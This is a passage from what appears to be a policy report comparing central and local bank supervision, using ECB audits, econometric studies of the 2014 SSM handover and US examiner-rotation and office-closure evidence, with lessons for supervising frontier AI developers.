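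Significant banks pay the ECB an average of about €5.8 million each in annual fees. Five frontier developers paying the same would raise €29 million a year, although a supervisor would presumably set their fees differently. The ECB's fees don't cover the salaries of national team members. In 2016 the auditors counted 27 separate budgets funding the SSM and found no legal requirement to publish a combined total. Without that total, it is hard to say whether centralization saved money.

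The Supervisory Board doesn't control its own budget or staff. The ECB's Executive Board manages both, and the Governing Council approves the budget, even though the ECB is supposed to keep monetary policy separate from supervision. The ECB's internal auditors estimated that they needed at least 16 people to check the new supervisory work, but the Governing Council approved seven. An AI supervisor inside a larger institution, such as the AI Office in the Commission, could also struggle to get staff for its own priorities.

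### Speed, consistency and what banks thought

After an inspection, a bank could wait up to 19 weeks for the final letter with recommendations, and the auditors warned that the findings might be out of date by then. Such a delay would matter more in AI, because a developer could release a new model before the supervisor finished its report on the previous one.

Mixed teams also duplicated work. National members sometimes took a question to specialists at their own authority while ECB members took the same question to specialists in Frankfurt. Some national members complained that coordinators said too little about why they wanted information and gave no feedback after receiving it.

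Supervision was not fully consistent. One national authority told the auditors that inspectors still relied on their own country's experience and that national practices were extremely different. Another saw noticeable differences between joint teams. Inspectors' skills also varied by country. In early 2015, only three national authorities could provide all the skills that inspections required, and one had almost none of them.

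The auditors also surveyed all 129 directly supervised banks and received 69 replies. Twenty-three banks said the quality of supervision away from their premises had improved under the SSM, 34 saw no change and eight said it was worse. Ten thought efficiency had improved and 17 thought it had deteriorated. Fifty-seven said the team members they had met knew enough about their bank's particular risks, which may be because the teams included national staff. Banks aren't neutral judges of their supervisors, and almost half didn't reply, but the answers give little support to the fear that central supervision would leave officials ignorant of individual banks.

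About half of the banks that replied worried that the ECB explained too little about how it reached its assessments. One mentioned a risk of "supervisory arbitrariness". Unlike US authorities, the ECB published only short extracts from its supervision manual. Keeping the details private may make assessments harder to game, but banks then can't easily check whether the ECB treats similar banks alike.

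### The limits of outside review

The audit is better evidence about the SSM's organization than about the quality of its supervision. The auditors could count the inspectors, but they had no access to bank files, inspection reports or the minutes of the Supervisory Board, so they could not check whether the inspectors had found the right problems. Neven Mates, the member of the Court responsible for the audit, says in Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight* that the ECB withheld many documents the auditors considered necessary. The ECB argued that the documents fell outside the auditors' mandate.

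The European Commission also had trouble getting information from the ECB. EU law requires the Commission to review the SSM every three years, and its first report, due at the end of 2015, was late. The Commission asked the ECB for information in July 2015, but the two institutions took until November to agree on terms for sharing confidential material. The ECB then declined to provide data on individual banks that the Commission wanted in order to assess the fees.

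In January 2018 the Court of Auditors published a second report, on how the ECB handles banks in crisis. According to a summary in Financial Institutions News, the ECB had a substantial framework and apparently enough resources, but needed to plan better and assign staff to the most urgent cases. The criticism is milder than in the first audit, though the second audit covers a narrower part of the ECB's work.

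### Reforms up to 2026

The ECB has since acted on several of the 2016 criticisms, some of them long after the auditors' deadlines.

| What the auditors wanted in 2016 | Deadline | Position in the ECB's report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation of some decisions to lower levels | Mid-2017 | Heads of work units took 1,395 of 2,549 decisions |
| A formal training curriculum | End of 2018 | A foundation programme had completed its second edition |
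| Public information on supervisory performance | End of 2018 | A framework for evaluating effectiveness was still in development |
| Faster inspection reports | None | Shorter inspections and more concise reports were due in 2026 |

Delegation has reduced the Governing Council's burden less than the table might suggest. The Council still adopted 1,154 decisions in 2025, only about a fifth fewer than in the first year. Almost half of all decisions still concerned whether people were fit to run banks. The ECB plans to streamline these and other decisions by the second half of 2026, and aims to approve the simplest changes to banks' capital within two weeks.

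The ECB has also changed its regular review of each bank. Independent experts assessed these reviews in 2023, and a year later the ECB began reforming them to make them more efficient and more focused on serious risks. Teams now spread much of the assessment over several years, and their formal decisions concentrate on the most severe problems. In 2025 the ECB issued its decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years. Some of the time saved comes from examining certain risks less often, so the earlier decisions do not by themselves show that supervision has improved.

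Aligning national practices has taken much longer than setting up the system. The ECB says it spent the SSM's first years on harmonization, yet in February 2025 it began another multi-year programme to make supervision more consistent. Language is one remaining difference, as 32 of the 113 directly supervised groups have asked for formal decisions in a language other than English.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed the euro area's financial system in 2025. According to the ECB, the IMF found that banking supervision had become significantly stronger since its previous review in 2018, but that fragmentation still kept the banking union from reaching its full potential.

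## Studies of banks moved from national to ECB supervision

The 2016 audit left open whether ECB supervision had made banks safer. Economists have studied this using banks' own figures. The handover in November 2014 makes the comparison easier because only the largest banks moved to the ECB, while smaller ones stayed with national authorities under the same capital rules. If both groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways, a gap that opened between them after the handover probably came from the change of supervisor.

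Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. In a German study by Haselmann and colleagues, a measure of how much risk banks report on their loans rose by 5.7 percentage points at the banks that moved to the ECB and fell by 1.2 points at the banks that stayed under national supervision. The estimated effect of the move is the difference between the two changes, 6.9 points. Looking only at the moved banks would attribute to the ECB the effects of everything else that happened to banks in those years. Comparing the two groups only after 2014 would confuse the effect of the supervisor with the effect of bank size.

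### One borrower, two banks

The German study measures risk weights. Riskier loans have higher weights, so banks need more capital, or owners' money, for them. The average risk weight at the moved banks was roughly 47% before the handover. At that weight, a €100 loan counts as €47, and a bank with a 10.5% capital requirement must hold about €4.90 of capital against it.

Large banks calculate these weights with their own models. The most important input is the estimated chance that the borrower will default within a year. Low estimates save a bank money, so supervisors review the models every year and can order a bank to make them more cautious.

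Haselmann and colleagues studied all 43 German banks that used their own models to estimate default risk. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the national authorities. Many German firms borrow from a bank in each group. Two banks lending to the same firm should estimate about the same chance that it will default, whatever the terms of their loans.

After the handover, risk weights at the moved banks rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other banks' weights for the same firms. A weight of 47% would become 54%, and the capital behind a €100 loan would rise from €4.90 to about €5.70. Default estimates rose by 4.1% in relative terms, so an estimate of 1.70% would become about 1.77%. This increase is too small to account for the whole rise in risk weights, so other inputs, such as how much a bank expects to lose when a borrower defaults, probably changed too. Actual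 losses on the loans did not change, which suggests that the ECB was judging the same risks more strictly.

When national authorities still supervised every bank, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks did for the same borrowers, yet their losses on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. From 2015 to 2017, after the ECB had taken over supervision of the larger banks, there was no detectable gap in risk weights or default estimates. The ECB had in effect raised the larger banks to the standard the smaller ones were already meeting. This is strong evidence that central supervision improves consistency, at least within Germany.

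Haselmann and colleagues blame capture. They also considered whether national supervisors were protecting the local economy, but then banks with heavy losses should have received lenient treatment too, and they didn't. A third possibility is that officials lacked the skill to find faults in the large banks' models, which tend to estimate more of the inputs themselves. Hiring better staff might solve that problem without moving supervision.

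The makeup of the ECB's supervisory teams also seems to have mattered. The teams for the smallest banks that moved to ECB supervision came almost entirely from national authorities. Excluding those banks, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points and the rise in default estimates was 8.3%. Across the euro area, average risk weights rose by about 3.2 points more at banks whose teams included many ECB and foreign officials than at banks whose teams were mostly national. An AI agency that borrowed most of its examiners from state or national authorities might also change less than its legal powers would suggest.

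A narrower test, among German banks of similar size, is harder to trust. According to the paper's text, risk weights were 2.2 points higher at banks with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, whose supervisory teams include fewer German officials. But according to the note beneath the figures, the higher risk weights were at banks with subsidiaries outside the euro area, which would reverse the finding. The share of German officials also differed by only about 3% between the two kinds of bank, which seems too little to have such an effect.

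### Did the ECB know less?

The German study also contains evidence against the ECB. A good risk model estimates a low chance of default for reliable borrowers and a high one for risky borrowers. At the larger of the banks moved to the ECB, the spread of these estimates relative to their average narrowed by 6% compared with banks under national supervision. Haselmann and colleagues reason that a well-informed supervisor would get banks to distinguish more sharply between good and bad borrowers. They conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but had less information about them.

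The paper also scores how well the models ranked borrowers by risk, judged by which borrowers later defaulted, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.634 to 0.614 at the larger moved banks and rose from 0.518 to 0.585 at the banks that stayed. The moved banks' models became worse at ranking safer borrowers, but they still scored higher overall. The paper gives no margin of error for the scores.

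The spread may also have narrowed because supervisors told banks to add a safety margin to every estimate. Suppose a bank puts two borrowers' chances of default at 1% and 3%, an average of 2%. Adding 0.13 percentage points to each raises the average to 2.13%. The spread relative to the average then falls by 6%, although the bank can tell its borrowers apart as well as before.

The moved banks may have added something like a flat margin to their default estimates. The larger ones raised their estimates by 8.3%, and a flat margin of that size would be more than enough to narrow the spread by 6%. The narrowing was also concentrated among the lowest estimates, where a flat margin makes the biggest proportional difference. This is evidence against the explanation that the moved banks were dropping risky borrowers, which should have narrowed the spread among the highest estimates.

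A flat margin added to every estimate can't explain the lower score for ranking borrowers, because it leaves their order unchanged. A minimum estimate could, because many safe borrowers would get the same figure. The German data don't show whether the ECB demanded margins or minimums. Both statistical measures also describe the banks' models, so they are only indirect evidence of what the supervisor knew. The evidence that the ECB lost information is therefore weaker than the evidence that it treated banks equally, though it fits the old worry that distant supervisors know less about the banks they oversee.

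The same question would be easier to test for AI, because a central and a local authority could examine the same model separately and compare their findings. Each German bank had only one supervisor at a time, so this comparison was impossible.

### Where the risky loans went

Higher risk weights make risky loans more expensive for a bank. After moving to ECB supervision, banks cut their lending by about 10% relative to other banks that lent to the same firm. The cut was about 15% deeper for the riskiest quarter of firms, and this difference was even larger for new loans. The moved banks also shed a large part of their poorly rated corporate bonds, and almost all of these bonds ended up with smaller banks.

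Total lending in Germany did not fall, because banks that stayed under national supervision lent more. But firms couldn't always replace one bank with another. Firms that had borrowed only from banks moved to ECB supervision ended up with about 10% less debt than firms that had borrowed only from banks that stayed under national supervision. Their sales were about 5% lower, and they had 2.5% fewer employees.

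Haselmann and colleagues leave open whether the shift of risky lending to small banks made the financial system safer. Governments can close a small bank more easily than a large one, so risky loans may do less damage when many small banks hold them. But small banks may manage risk less well, and the more lenient supervisor now oversees more of the risky lending.

A law that centralized AI supervision only above a computing-power threshold could similarly shift some risky business to smaller developers. The comparison is limited because a small developer can't train a frontier model that a large one abandons, whereas a small bank can make many of the loans that a large bank turns down. But a small developer could still, for example, sell a weaker model with fewer safeguards to customers whom the large developers refuse.

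### Loan records from 15 countries

One country's banks may not be typical. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019, revised December 2020) uses credit registers, the official records of how much each bank has lent to each firm, from 15 European countries. The data contain more than 280 million observations from June 2012 to December 2017, though the main results come from fewer countries because some registers had gaps. The paper measures a borrower's risk by the share of its debt on which payments were more than 90 days late.

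Under the ECB, banks lent less to firms that were behind on their payments. A one-standard-deviation worsening in a borrower's payment record reduced its credit by about 8% in Italy, Spain and Portugal, which the euro area's debt crisis had hit hard, and by about 5% elsewhere. For a firm behind on everything it owed, the reductions were 43% in those three countries and 36% elsewhere.

Firms without late payments received more credit, about 11% more in the crisis-hit countries. Lending to more productive industries didn't fall. The moved banks also lent less to firms that went on to default, so they weren't just cutting off sound firms in temporary trouble. Altavilla and colleagues think the ECB was curbing banks' practice of continuing to lend to failing firms to avoid admitting that earlier loans had gone bad.

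The evidence for an effect on lending is much weaker outside the crisis-hit countries. When Altavilla and colleagues compared banks lending to the same firm at the same time, as the German study does, the effect on late payers remained in Italy, Spain and Portugal but disappeared elsewhere. Haselmann and colleagues, however, found that risk weights rose about equally in crisis-hit countries and the rest of the euro area. These results are compatible, since a supervisor can demand more capital everywhere and still change lending mainly where banks had many bad loans to hide.

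The two studies conflict more directly over whether risk moved to nationally supervised banks. Altavilla and colleagues added up each firm's credit from all its banks and found that other lenders did not make up for the cuts by ECB-supervised banks. If anything, nationally supervised banks also cut lending to firms that were behind on payments. One reason for the conflict may be that the studies define risk differently. A firm that is already missing payments is unattractive to any new lender, while a firm with a high estimated chance of default may still be a profitable customer. Nationally supervised banks also had more capacity to take on risk in Germany, where the ECB took over supervision of 67% of banking assets, compared with 86% in Italy and 89% in Spain.

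### Staff, incentives or institutions

Altavilla and colleagues have been less consistent about why the ECB had this effect. In the ECB working paper version, *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (2020), they credited the number and quality of the central supervisor's staff and rejected changes in incentives as an explanation. By the December 2020 revision they had two other explanations. The effect was stronger for very large banks and in countries with weaker public institutions, as measured by World Bank scores for matters such as corruption and the rule of law.

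Altavilla and colleagues used bank size to test for capture. The largest bank in a small country may have great influence over its national supervisor even if it is minor by European standards. If capture were the main problem, moving such banks to the ECB should have had an especially strong effect, but it didn't. The effect was stronger only for banks that were large in absolute terms, with assets above roughly €300 billion. They concluded that the ECB was taking account of the harm that a very large bank can do abroad.

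This weakens the German evidence for capture but doesn't rule capture out. Germany's largest banks are also large by European standards, so German data alone can't separate a bank's influence over its supervisor from the harm it could do in other countries.

A third account, in the conference slides *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (2024), combines resources, incentives and institutions. Altavilla and colleagues measured resources by the share of national supervisors with postgraduate qualifications, their hours of training and their number per bank. They measured incentives by bank size and by whether a bank's borrowers were in industries that employed many people, since a national supervisor might hesitate to cut off credit to a big employer. For institutions, they added the quality of insolvency law to their measures of governance. The study is due to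 appear in the *Journal of Finance*.

The effect on risky lending appears in every version of the paper, so it deserves more confidence than any one explanation of it. Three members of the team, Altavilla, Boucinha and Smets, worked at the ECB, so confirmation from outside researchers would be useful. Which explanation is right matters for AI supervision. If the ECB did better because it had more and better staff, a well-funded national authority could match it. More money would not help if national supervisors had little reason to be strict.

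### Capital, investment and steadier lending

Other studies use banks' published accounts, which cover more institutions but show much less about individual loans. According to Baum and colleagues, Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes found in 2017 that banks moved to ECB supervision cut lending more than other banks, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. Baum and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Avignone and co-authors, which found that ECB supervision made banks more stable.

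The reform that made the banks more stable may also have hurt their customers. *Out with the New, In with the Old?* (Ampudia, Beck and Popov, 2021) matched 188,600 firms in ten euro-area countries with their main banks, 294 in all. After the reform, firms that borrowed from banks moved to ECB supervision reduced their intangible assets, such as research and development, compared with other firms. They put more into tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, and held more cash. Intangible investment fell most in industries that depend on innovation.

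The likely reason is that a stricter bank wants collateral it can seize and sell if the borrower defaults, and a machine is better collateral than a research project. Ampudia and colleagues also found that the moved banks lent less and that labour productivity fell at the affected firms. They warn that central supervision could slow the shift to a knowledge-based economy.

Other evidence only partly supports that warning. Altavilla and colleagues found no fall in lending to more productive industries, although firms in a productive industry may not invest much in research. Employment at affected firms eventually rose in the ten-country study but fell in the German one. The argument also doesn't apply directly to AI, because an AI supervisor doesn't affect what a developer can offer as collateral. The supervisor could slow innovation in other ways, such as by delaying releases.

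Baum and colleagues covered the longest period, 2010 to 2021, and about 3,800 banks in 18 countries, including 126 banks that came under ECB supervision. They measured how far each bank's loan growth in a given year differed from its own average and from the average for other banks that year. Under ECB supervision, these swings were about 17% smaller and capital ratios were about 1.5 percentage points higher. Loan growth was also lower, but that estimate was too uncertain to be given much weight. Borrowers may be willing to accept slightly slower credit growth if the bank is less likely to stop lending suddenly.

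Stability improved more in countries where fewer national supervisors had postgraduate qualifications or where supervisors had received less training. This supports the view that staff and skills explain part of the ECB's effect, though the statistical evidence is weak.

Banks that stayed under national supervision increased their lending faster in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the industry. Baum and colleagues regard this as a benefit of a more stable banking system. It could also be the same movement of business that Haselmann and colleagues found in Germany, but Baum and colleagues didn't have the loan records that would show how risky the new lending was. The risk measures of the nationally supervised banks didn't worsen, which is mildly reassuring.

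Baum and colleagues call their bank-level analysis descriptive, because the banks that entered ECB supervision after 2014 were not selected at random. They also found that setbacks in lending at big banks had a weaker link with economic growth after 2014, but every country in the sample joined the new system, so there was no outside group to compare them with.

### Testing the comparisons

Banks knew about the handover long before it happened. Governments agreed on its main terms in December 2012, and the law appeared in October 2013, when the ECB also announced its review of banks' assets. Any improvements banks made to their books in 2013 would make the later change look too small. Some banks might also have improved their books only for the review and let them worsen afterward, so a study of the months around the handover could mistake a temporary improvement for a lasting effect.

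*Stressed Banks*, by Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, found evidence of such a clean-up. Banks facing the review sold risky securities and reduced lending after it was announced, then bought riskier securities again once it was over. In the meantime, investors outside the banking system took on some of the risk. Ampudia and colleagues also found that intangible investment began to fall during the review, before the ECB had taken over. AI developers could behave the same way around a scheduled examination, which is another argument for year-round supervision.

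The main results on risk weights and risky lending hold up fairly well against this objection. When Haselmann and colleagues left out the whole period between announcement and handover, the effect on risk weights became slightly larger. Altavilla and colleagues tested various false, earlier start dates for ECB supervision. In the crisis-hit countries, they found no significant change in lending to late payers until the second half of 2014, when the ECB took over.

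The difference in size between the two groups is a harder problem. The German banks that moved averaged €205 billion in assets, compared with €24 billion for those that stayed. Haselmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on several narrower sets of banks and loans.

| Comparison in the German study | Relative rise in risk weights (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All moved banks against all that stayed | 7.1 |
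| Period between announcement and handover left out | 7.8 |
| Three largest banks left out | 6.4 |
| Seven largest banks left out | 6.0 |
| Only banks with assets below €50 billion | 4.1 |
| Only loans without collateral | 6.8 |
| Invented €15 billion cut-off among banks below €30 billion | 0.2 (no detectable effect) |

The invented cut-off is a placebo test that treats the larger of the banks that stayed under national supervision as if they had moved. There is no effect at this cut-off, so size alone doesn't seem to produce the main result. The smaller effect among banks below €50 billion may mean that size explains part of it. But the ECB teams for these banks consisted mostly of national officials, so one would expect a weaker effect anyway.

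Altavilla and colleagues compared the three smallest banks that moved to ECB supervision in each country with the three largest that stayed under national supervision, and again found the effect only in the crisis-hit countries. Baum and colleagues ran a placebo test on large banks that had stayed under national supervision and found no effect on any of their measures. But even the largest of those banks were mostly smaller than the ones that moved, so the test can't rule out a cause that affected only Europe's biggest banks.

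The obvious alternative explanation is that regulators were introducing tougher capital requirements in the same years, including surcharges for the most important banks. Altavilla and colleagues point out that most of the new rules applied to all banks. Haselmann and colleagues excluded the moved banks that faced the surcharges and still found that the other moved banks had turned away from risky firms.

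Countries that were in the EU but not the banking union offer another check, since their banks faced many of the same EU rules without a change of supervisor. Altavilla and colleagues used the Czech Republic and Romania, and Ampudia and colleagues used Denmark, Hungary and the UK. Neither team found a change at the banks that would have moved to ECB supervision if their countries had joined the banking union. The Czech and Romanian test included only three such banks in each country, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

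Another weakness is that the handover affected the comparison group, the banks that stayed under national supervision. National authorities lent the ECB hundreds of officials. If they watched their remaining banks less closely as a result, part of the gap between the two groups would reflect weaker national supervision after 2014, and the studies would overstate how much stricter the ECB was than the national authorities had been before the handover.

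## Studies of state and federal bank supervision in the United States

In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns at many of the same banks, so researchers can separate the supervisor's effect from the bank's much more easily than in the European studies, which had to compare different banks. American records also cover events with no close European equivalent, including the sudden loss of most of a region's supervisors and a federal decision to exempt some banks from state law.

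An American bank operates under either a national or a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. A bank with a state charter answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Large banks tend to choose national charters to avoid dealing with many states, while small banks tend to prefer state charters, which cost less. Banks can switch from one to the other.

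### Two examiners, one bank

A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork encouraged state and federal examiners to take turns examining healthy state-chartered banks, instead of both examining them every time. Examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses confidential records of these examinations from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule determines who comes next, a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner, and neither examiner should see the bank in worse condition more often than the other.

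Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge with another bank.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. The federal share was 73% at banks that the states shared with the Federal Reserve and 60% at banks they shared with the FDIC. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. After a first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and in the state examination that followed, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 5 per 100. Federal and state examiners applied identical rules. They disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the rating that depends most on judgement.

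Banks held a little more capital, reported slightly more late loans and made slightly lower profits after federal examinations than after state ones, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began tidying their accounts in the six months before a federal examination was due, much as European banks did before the ECB's review.

Agarwal and colleagues used the 1994 law for a second test. They looked at state-chartered banks before and after state and federal examiners began alternating, and compared them with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Once federal examiners came only every other time, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Alternating had weakened the influence of the stricter federal examiners, which is a drawback of any plan for central and local AI supervisors to alternate.

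### Why state examiners were more lenient

The gap between state and federal ratings varied a lot from state to state, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for conditions associated with a larger gap. Each row of the table describes a change of one standard deviation, a measure of how much values vary.

| Condition | Increase in state leniency relative to federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
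| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% |
| Weaker growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less state spending on training examiners | About 10% |

Unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state examiners were protecting the local economy. Downgrading a bank can lead to its closure or its sale to an outsider, and the state then loses jobs and lending. This roughly fits the theory of spillovers, since much of the cost of a bank failure falls on a national insurance fund.

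States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference. A state that wanted to supervise a frontier developer well might therefore gain more from hiring a few specialists than from building a large department.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues listed capture by the industry among the explanations for leniency. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door" between supervisors and banks. If examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by banks, moves into finance should have been most common in the most lenient states, but these states had fewer such moves. This test is not decisive, because the paper also treats moves into finance as a sign of skill. Skilled examiners could be both stricter and more employable,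 which would hide any effect of the revolving door. The greater leniency towards large banks also fits several explanations, since large banks pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand.

### The state supervisors' objections

Soon after the first draft of the study appeared, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors wrote to the economists that they had misunderstood how examinations work (CSBS, 2012). It said that state and federal examiners share information, often attend the same meetings and sometimes agree on a rating together, whoever is formally in charge. Rehm, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, reported the same complaint from a federal supervisor, Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

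Cooperation of this kind should make the state and federal ratings more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differed so consistently. The study probably understates how far apart the ratings would be if state and federal examiners worked separately. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the group of banks that state and FDIC examiners usually visit together.

California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. That is true of any one bank, but Amit Seru, one of the study's economists, replied that over 15 years, banks should have deteriorated before state examinations about as often as before federal ones.

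CSBS also pointed out that in the 2012 draft the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade, which would make it more active and not simply stricter. This objection doesn't hold for the 2013 version, in which the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades but only 46% of the upgrades at the banks it shared with the states.

The letter is more persuasive about what the study leaves out. The paper opens with Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail in the United States, but the two authorities that disagreed over it were both federal. The rotation covers only banks with good ratings, and those in the Federal Reserve System must also have less than $10 billion in assets. CSBS noted that the banks that destabilized the financial system in 2008 were far larger, that federal agencies supervised the biggest of them, and that those agencies never classed the ones they rescued as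 problem banks. A federal supervisor could therefore be stricter than a state with small banks and still be too lenient with very large ones.

Federal agencies also disagree with each other, and banks can exploit this. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency for savings banks, after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) increased scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals. Moving AI supervision to the federal level would not by itself make it consistent if several federal agencies shared the work.

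### Whether the stricter rating was the better one

The state supervisors' most serious objection was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues answered that leniency was associated with worse outcomes. States with a larger gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay the government's bailout money. For each standard deviation by which federal examiners rated a bank more harshly than state examiners did, the bank was also about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later.

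The comparison between states is weak evidence that leniency caused the failures. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, and banks fail more often there anyway. The results for individual banks are more convincing because they adjust for each bank's earlier ratings and lasting characteristics.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides a better test of the effects of strictness. When the 2008 financial crisis began, the rotation happened to assign some banks to federal examiners and others to state examiners. Supervisors were soon so short of staff that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. A bank assigned to a stricter examiner early on therefore tended to face stricter supervision for the rest of the crisis.

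Stricter supervision made banks admit more losses and pay out less to shareholders. It also raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4%. Most of the extra failures were banks that had lost heavily on housing. Supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and the insurance fund lost less on them. State leniency had evidently kept open some banks that a stricter examiner would have closed.

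But stricter supervision had a drawback that the earlier study had missed. The banks subject to it cut lending of every kind, including business loans that rarely defaulted in the crisis, and reduced staff and branches. State examiners who worried about the local economy therefore had reason to. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile in a crisis.

### The supervisors who did not move to Dallas

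Centralizing supervision usually means moving the work from one office to another, and the move can be dangerous. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied a move that went badly, in the supervision of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts, and the one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas.

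Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's representatives in Congress had blocked the move. According to the 2017 version by Kandrac and Schlusche, Arkansas's influence weakened after a powerful senator died in 1977. In 1983 the national board approved a move to Dallas, which had a better airport. The regional bank's president warned that supervisors' skills were hard to find in any job market and that keeping the staff was essential. The move went ahead within months. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned, including its chief.

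Only two of the 11 who stayed were field supervisors. They split a region of 550,000 square miles and almost 500 thrifts, or about 250 each. Later in the savings and loan crisis, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum. A separate group of federal examiners, who checked the thrifts' accounts but had little power to act on what they found, lost fewer people. Even so, examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day.

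The thrifts quickly took advantage. Compared with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules, they moved about 7% of their assets into riskier property loans and investments by the end of 1985. They grew 15% to 21% faster over roughly two years. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting devices such as counting goodwill as capital. Without these devices, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

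The energy industry does not seem to explain the effect, although Texas had experienced an oil-driven property boom by the early 1980s and oil prices were falling by the time the office moved. The effect was about as strong in the rest of the region as in Texas, and it also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had other supervisors, showed no such change.

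Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. This rough estimate is based on the extra risks the thrifts took and how much such risks raised the chance of failure in other regions. The published version (2021) also attributes higher costs per failure to delays in closing thrifts that were already insolvent.

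Hiring replacements took years, partly because the Reagan administration was reducing the federal workforce. In early 1986, the other 11 regions agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The thrifts stopped adding risk once the loaned staff arrived.

Those outsiders knew almost nothing about the individual thrifts, so local knowledge can't have been essential for stopping the worst behaviour. Having enough competent people mattered more. The outsiders might have done even better with local knowledge, and nobody knows how many problems they missed.

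The two supervisors who stayed had the same legal powers as before, and the rules for thrifts had not changed. A law that transfers AI supervision to a central body could likewise leave developers with little real oversight if it ended local supervision before the central body had hired and trained its staff. The ECB avoided the worst of this by recruiting for a year before the handover and keeping national officials on its teams. AI supervisors would have less margin for error, because an office could empty if a handful of specialists left.

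### How far away the examiner sits

Supervisors can end up knowing less about banks even if they keep the same number of staff. The OCC is based in Washington but had more than 60 field offices, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examined banks whose field office closed, to test whether the information examiners gain by being nearby outweighs the risk of capture. These banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks did the opposite, so the better information seems to have outweighed the greater risk of capture.

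*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, found similar results across all three federal bank supervisors. It studied small banks between 2002 and 2013. To keep the local economy the same, it compared banks whose supervisor closed its nearby office with banks in the same county that had a different supervisor. Banks affected by a closure increased lending by 6% to 10%, mostly in riskier loans, and set aside less money for losses. Those affected before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail during it. The effects grew with the distance to the new office.

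Lim and colleagues found no sign that agencies closed offices because the banks around them were doing well or badly, which would have distorted the comparison. Agencies tended to close offices near a regional headquarters whose own workload had fallen, for reasons that had little to do with the banks affected.

Distance also affects examiners' ratings. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to predict the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from earlier ratings and financial data. The model explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. The rest may reflect what examiners learned privately or their own judgement. Examiners based at least 50 miles from a company gave ratings slightly closer to the model's predictions, by 0.033 of a grade, which suggests that they had less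 to add to the existing data. On-site examinations moved ratings further from the predictions, mainly at banks without publicly traded shares.

These differences are small, but largest where outsiders know least. Frontier developers may be an extreme case because, although they publish some test results, outsiders can't check most of what they do with unreleased models. A supervisor could therefore learn more from visiting them than from visiting a listed bank.

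The distance studies are about where examiners work, and the rotation study is about whom they work for, so their findings are compatible. The examiners in all three distance studies worked for federal agencies, and those closer to the banks seem to have supervised better. The lenient examiners in the rotation study worked for states with an interest in the local economy. Together, the findings favour federal examiners based near the firm over state examiners or federal examiners in Washington.

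Supervision can vary even within a single agency. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some Federal Reserve examiners were persistently tougher than others, and that average strictness changed over time. Examiners were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, strictest in 2014 and more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Inconsistency in federal supervision can therefore affect the whole country at once.

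### When a federal agency set aside state lending laws

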